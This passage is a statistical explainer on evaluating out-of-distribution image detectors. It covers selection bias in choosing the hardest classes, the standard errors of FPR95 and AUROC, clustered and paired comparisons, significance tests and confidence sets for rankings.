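A simple model shows how much the first error matters. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from ImageNet. In the model, each of the 12,563 classes in the 2022 pool has a true severity, which is the average confidence the detector would give to an unlimited supply of images from that class. These severities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Within each class, the confidence varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.25.

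Galil and colleagues use 150 estimation images per class. The standard error of a severity score, which is its typical distance from the true severity, is then

0.25 / √150 ≈ 0.020

The truly hardest 1,000 classes have an average severity of 0.723. The table shows what a tester gets by choosing the 1,000 classes with the highest scores in a sample.

| Estimation images per class | Standard error | Wrongly chosen classes | True average severity of the group | Average on the estimation images |
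|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.112 | about 530 | 0.663 | 0.805 |
| 20 | 0.056 | about 320 | 0.702 | 0.746 |
| 150 | 0.020 | about 125 | 0.720 | 0.726 |

With 150 images, about one class in eight is wrongly chosen, but the group's true average severity is only 0.003 too low because most of the mistakes involve classes close to the border. A wrongly chosen class is on average 0.025 less severe than the class it displaces. With five images, more than half of the classes are wrong and the group's true average is 0.06 too low.

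The size of the loss depends on the correlation r between the true severities and the estimated ones:

r = 0.12 / √(0.12² + standard error²)

The truly hardest group is 0.223 above the pool's average, and the chosen group is r times as far above it. The value of r is 0.986 with 150 images and 0.73 with five.

The middle levels differ because classes are packed closely around the median. The 1,000 classes in level 5 cover a range of only about 0.024, little more than one standard error. Even with 150 images, about 570 of them belong in other levels. These errors go in both directions, so the level's average severity hardly changes, and the score at level 5 can be accurate even if the list of classes is mostly wrong. Anyone using the published lists to identify which classes are moderately hard for a detector should allow for these errors.

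### What separate test images correct

In every row of the table, the chosen group looks harder on the estimation images than it is, because choosing the highest scores also selects for unusually confusing samples. On new images, the group's average falls back towards the pool's average, an effect called regression to the mean.

In the model, the expected true severity of a class lies between its score and the pool's average. A class that scores 0.80 has an expected true severity of 0.66 if the score is based on five images, and 0.79 if it is based on 150.

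This effect biased ImageNet-v2, a well-known copy of ImageNet's test set. Its makers tried to match the original images on selection frequency, the share of human annotators who agree that an image shows its labeled class. They estimated this share from ten annotators per image. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) measured the frequencies again with new annotators and found a gap of about 5% between the two supposedly matched sets. The makers had used the first measurements to choose images, so those measurements were no longer unbiased estimates for the chosen images.

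Galil and colleagues use separate test images, which removes this bias, so the AUROC they measure is correct on average for the classes in the group. But the group still lacks the hard classes that the ranking missed, so this AUROC tends to overestimate the detector's worst-case performance.

### How large a lead has to be at level 10

The missed classes matter for the proof by Galil and colleagues that the winner at level 10, A, also beats the loser, B, on K, the group chosen for B. As with errors from ranking by mean confidence, A's true lead has to exceed the amount by which A's chosen group is too easy. Here that amount is

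δ = AUROC(A, Z) − AUROC(A, Z*)

where Z is the group chosen for A and Z* is the truly hardest group of the same size. The measured lead also contains test error, so it has to exceed δ plus a margin for that error.

Suppose that AUROC falls by 0.01 for every 0.01 rise in a group's average severity. With 150 estimation images, δ would be about 0.003. Adding a margin of 0.005 for test error, A would need a lead of more than 0.008. With five estimation images, δ would be about 0.06. A could then score 0.63 on its chosen group and 0.57 on its truly hardest one, while B scores 0.60 on K. If K happens to be Z*, A leads by 0.03 at level 10 but trails B by 0.03 on K.

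Missing some of B's hardest classes raises B's score, which can only shrink A's lead, so the condition doesn't include B's selection error. If both detectors have the same selection error, it cancels out of the lead, but A's lead still has to exceed δ.

The errors may also differ between detectors. In the model, doubling the image-to-image spread from 0.25 to 0.50 increases the underestimate of the group's severity from 0.003 to 0.012. A detector whose confidence varies more from image to image therefore gets a slightly easier level 10.

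A tester can get a rough upper limit for δ by scoring the chosen group on the estimation images as well as the test images. If the tester ranks the classes by AUROC instead of mean confidence, then on average

AUROC on estimation images ≤ AUROC(A, Z*) ≤ AUROC on test images

The first part holds because the chosen group has the lowest AUROC of all groups, including Z*, on the estimation images. The second holds because no group is truly harder than Z*. The gap between the two measured scores is therefore, on average, at least δ. In the model with 150 images, the corresponding gap in severity is 0.006, about twice the real loss.

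### Standard errors of FPR95 and AUROC

The second kind of error arises even when the choice of classes is perfect. FPR95 is an average of 1s for accepted OOD images and 0s for flagged ones. If the true rate is p, each number is 1 with probability p, and its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent images divides the variance by n, so

standard error of FPR95 = √[p(1 − p)/n]

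Halving the error takes four times as many images. The error is largest when the rate p is 50% and smaller near 0% or 100%. For EVA02-L's FPR95 of 65.0% on the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k, the error is 1.86 percentage points.

The formula treats the threshold as fixed, but it is also estimated from a sample. Rozumnyi and colleagues set the threshold with 48,365 ID images, so the true share of ID images it accepts has a standard error of only about 0.1 percentage points around 95%. With 500 ID images, the standard error would be about 1 point, which is enough to matter if many OOD images score close to the threshold.

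AUROC compares every ID image with every OOD image, so both samples contribute to its error. For each OOD image, let u be the share of ID images that score lower, as in the repaired class ranking. For each ID image, let v be the share of OOD images that score lower. With n OOD images and N ID images,

standard error of AUROC ≈ √[variance of u / n + variance of v / N]

The first toy detector, with four ID and four OOD images, had an AUROC of 0.81. Its values of u are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0, and its values of v are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. Each set has a variance of 0.057, so the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.17, which is too large for us to learn much about the detector from so few images.

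Each severity level has 50,000 images of each kind. At level 10, where AUROC is close to 0.5, the values of u and v should be spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. Each then has a variance of about 1/12, so the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.002. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of about 0.0026, and doubling that gives the margin of 0.005 used above.

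### Checking the formula on fourteen datasets

Rozumnyi and colleagues drew the random samples from COOD as part of a larger check of the FPR95 formula. They drew 1,000 samples of 655 images from each of 14 OOD datasets and repeated this for eight classifiers. For each classifier and dataset, they picked the confidence function that did best on the full dataset and used it for every sample. The table shows some of the results for EVA02-L. Its last column compares the ranking of all 21 confidence functions on a sample with their ranking on the full dataset.

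| Dataset | FPR95, full dataset | Standard deviation over samples | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.43 points | 0.970 |
| COOD | 13.8% | 1.30 points | 0.952 |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0% | 1.23 points | 0.974 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 1.82 points | 0.978 |
| ImageNet-1k-OOD | 48.2% | 1.89 points | 0.985 |

The average over the samples was within 0.13 points of the result on the full dataset in all 112 combinations of classifier and dataset. The standard deviations matched the formula to within 0.10 points after a correction for sampling from a finite set, which multiplies the predicted error by √[(N − n)/(N − 1)] when n images come from a dataset of N. The correction matters for ImageNet-O, where the 655 sampled images are a third of the dataset, because it lowers the predicted error from 1.50 points to the observed value of 1.23.

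The standard deviation, averaged over the datasets, was between 1.39 and 1.80 points, depending on the classifier. The spread between datasets was much larger, at 12.7 to 16.4 points. The choice of dataset therefore affects a single detector's FPR95 much more than having only 655 images does.

This doesn't settle how much the choice of dataset matters for a ranking, because a hard dataset can raise every detector's FPR95 by 15 points without changing their order. The rank correlations are more relevant, and averaged between 0.95 and 1.00 for every classifier and dataset. But the order can still change at the top, where scores are close. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best two confidence functions are less than 3 points apart for all eight classifiers, and for EVA02-L they tie at 65.0%. Rozumnyi and colleagues therefore don't present their best results as a definitive ranking.

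Reporting the best of 21 functions also introduces a selection effect. The function that performs best on a set of images probably does so partly by chance, so its FPR95 would tend to be slightly higher on new images.

### Sampling images or sampling classes

These experiments resample individual images. A random sample of 655 images from SSB-hard includes about 480 of its 980 classes, so the easy and hard classes largely balance out. A test with the same number of images from only a few classes would be much less reliable.

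Suppose that the average FPR95 is 50% and that the rates for single classes have a standard deviation τ of 25 points. For m randomly chosen classes with n images each,

standard error² = τ²/m + [p(1 − p) − τ²]/(m·n)

The first term comes from the choice of classes and the second from the choice of images within them.

| Test set | Images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 650 classes, 1 image each | 650 | 2.0 points |
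| 13 classes, 50 images each | 650 | 7.1 points |
| 1,000 classes, 50 images each | 50,000 | 0.8 points |

The simple formula √[p(1 − p)/n] would give 2.0 points for each of the first two sets and 0.2 points for the third, where the right value is about four times as large.

The error to report depends on whether the results need to apply to classes beyond those tested. A food-sorting company that will only encounter the same 13 kinds of stray object can treat the classes as fixed, which removes the first term and leaves an error of 1.7 points. A researcher who wants to generalize to other unseen classes has to include that term.

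Language-model tests have the same problem when several questions refer to one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for such tests. Applied to FPR95, with s as the 1 or 0 for each image and s̄ as their average, the method adds a term to the ordinary squared error:

(1/n²) · sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the total number of images, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different images from the same class. If images of a class tend to pass or fail together, most of these products are positive and the error grows. If all images of each class always had the same result, each class would count as a single observation.

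This method needs a fairly large number of classes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, and reports that the approximation also fails for clustered questions. NINCO has 5,879 images but only 64 classes, so it looks small for this method.

### Why shared images give sharper comparisons

The error of a difference between two detectors can be much smaller than the error of either score. If both take the same test, an unusually confusing batch of images will tend to lower both scores, and much of this bad luck cancels when we subtract one from the other. With standard errors a and b and a correlation ρ between the two errors,

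standard error of the difference = √(a² + b² − 2ρab)

Suppose that two detectors' AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.004. If the errors are independent, the difference between the AUROCs has a standard error of 0.0057. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, that standard error falls to 0.0025. A lead of 0.008 would be 1.4 standard errors in the first case, which could easily be chance, and 3.2 in the second, which is strong evidence. Independent tests would need five times as many images to match the precision of the correlated case.

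Suppose that, when FPR95 is measured, A accepts 300 of 1,000 OOD images and B accepts 270, and that both accept 250 of the same images. The whole difference comes from the 50 images that only A accepts and the 20 that only B accepts. Counting only those disagreements gives B a lead of 3.0 points with a standard error of 0.8. Someone who had only the two totals and treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.0 points and call the result inconclusive.

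*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons because they add precision without new data. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends them from two models to any number using repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests whether the models' average scores differ after accounting for question difficulty. With two models, this is equivalent to the ordinary paired test.

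Model-specific groups lose part of this advantage because the detectors share the same ID images but not the same OOD images, except where their groups overlap. Suppose the ID and OOD images each contribute half of the variance of an AUROC, and only the ID parts are correlated, at 0.8. If two scores each have a standard error of 0.004, their difference has a standard error of 0.0044, which is between the values for fully shared and fully independent tests.

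With 50,000 images per level, this loss of precision is often tolerable. More images make the measured lead more precise, but they don't remove the part of it that comes from testing the detectors on different classes.

### Tests for a difference between two detectors

DeLong's test is the usual way to compare two AUROCs measured on the same images. It treats each AUROC as an average over pairs of images and estimates the variance of both AUROCs and their covariance. It then divides the difference between the AUROCs by its standard error, as *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes. If the result is above 1.96 or below -1.96, the p-value is below 0.05, which means that a difference at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the two detectors were equally good.

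*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that DeLong's test requires models that are fixed before the test and test cases that are independent random draws from the population of interest. Tuning a detector on the test images, or using them to pick the best of 21 confidence functions, violates the first condition. The second can fail when images come in classes. With many images from few classes, the test may give a tiny p-value for a difference that would disappear with other classes.

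A class-level bootstrap deals with this by resampling whole classes. Because the AUROC of a group is the average over its classes, the tester needs only one number per class:

1. For each class, subtract B's AUROC from A's.
2. Draw classes at random, as many as the test contains, allowing repeats.
3. Average their differences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

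Suppose that A leads B by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across classes. With 64 classes, the range would run from about −0.01 to 0.05, so B might be better. With 1,000 classes, it would run from about 0.013 to 0.027. The method assumes that the classes are like independent draws from the classes that matter to the user. It would count twenty species of sparrow as twenty independent classes, although a detector that fails on one will probably fail on others. The steps above also keep the ID images fixed, so if there are few of them, the tester has to resample them too.

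The 1,000 classes in level 10 were chosen because they ranked as the hardest in the pool, rather than at random, so resampling only those classes doesn't capture the uncertainty about which classes are in the pool. To include it, the tester has to resample the whole pool, choose a new hardest group each time, and score that group on the test images.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two detectors, A and B, using the difference between their scores on each dataset. It ranks these differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the total of the ranks for A's wins with the total for B's wins. If A's leads on five datasets are 3, 1, −2, 5 and 4 points, A's wins have a rank total of 13 and B's single win has a total of 2. The two-sided p-value is 0.19, which is weak evidence of a difference between the detectors. Even if A won on all five datasets, the p-value would be 0.06. OpenOOD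 has five test sets for ImageNet-1k, so results from a single classifier on those sets can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold with this test.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) used the Wilcoxon test on a larger scale, comparing six detectors in 54 scenarios that combined 27 OOD datasets with two network designs. It tested whether a detector that is good at flagging OOD images is also good at flagging the classifier's mistakes, and found that pairwise comparisons of the detectors differed between the two tasks.

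The test assumes that the scenarios are independent, but these 54 share three ID datasets and two network designs, so the p-values may be too small. Only 18 of the scenarios involve unseen classes. The others use altered images, such as blurred or brightened ones, or attacks designed to fool the network. Comparing six detectors in pairs also takes 15 tests. If the detectors were all equally good and the tests were independent, there would still be a 54% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

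A small p-value can also accompany a small effect. In another experiment, Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified images from the data used to fit one detector. The share of the classifier's errors that the detector caught rose from 0.75 to 0.77, with a p-value of about 3 in a billion. Its precision, the share of flagged images that were really errors, fell, with a p-value of 0.0016, although the average was 0.68 both before and after.

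### Confidence sets for ranks

*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for measuring how uncertain a rank is, which tests of single pairs don't directly show. Its example ranks five areas of the United States by a measure of how well children from poorer families do later in life.

| Area | Estimate | Standard error | Rank | 95% confidence set for the rank |
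|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 5 | 4 to 5 |

Trenton's set of possible ranks comes from confidence intervals for its difference from each of the other four areas. The intervals are wide enough that all four contain the true differences with 95% probability. The interval for Linton lies entirely below zero, so Linton is clearly better than Trenton. The interval for Albany lies entirely above zero, so Albany is clearly worse. The other two intervals include zero, so Trenton could rank anywhere from second to fourth.

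Wider intervals can cover every pair of areas at once, which gives confidence sets for the whole ranking. The same calculations can show which areas might be among the best few. In this example, only Linton can be first, but four areas could be in the top two.

Mogstad and colleagues show that when more than two items are ranked, the range of ranks found by repeatedly resampling the data and ranking everything again can miss the true rank too often, especially if some items are nearly tied. Suppose ten detectors are almost equally good and the best one happens to come eighth in the test. Its resampled ranks will scatter around eighth place and may seldom include first.

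*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) provides software for the method. The method requires estimates with approximately normal errors and a good estimate of how those errors vary together. The errors don't have to be independent, so the method can use the extra precision of a shared test. It can also handle model-specific groups if the tester includes the correlation from the shared ID images.

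Separating classifiers in a large ranking requires much larger differences in their scores. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the 137,550 pairs of the 525 classifiers would require a difference of about five standard errors for each pair. If the difference between two classifiers has a standard error of 0.0025, they would have to be about 0.013 apart in AUROC. The software reduces this requirement by simulating how the errors vary together. Even so, many classifiers could have wide confidence sets at level 10, where the scores are close together and near chance.

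Mogstad and colleagues found a similar pattern. The confidence sets for ranks were fairly narrow among the 50 most populous areas, but when the researchers ranked all areas, they often couldn't tell whether a given area was relatively good or bad.

A confidence set at level 10 covers a classifier's rank when each classifier is tested on the group of classes chosen for it. The set doesn't include δ, because resampling the test images leaves the same hard classes out of the group every time.

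The method could also show how uncertain the order of the unseen classes is. In the normal model with 150 estimation images, about 1,760 classes score either above the cut-off for the hardest 1,000 or less than two standard errors below it. Covering all the classes at once would require a longer list. A tester could publish such a list with level 10 to show readers which other classes might belong in that level.
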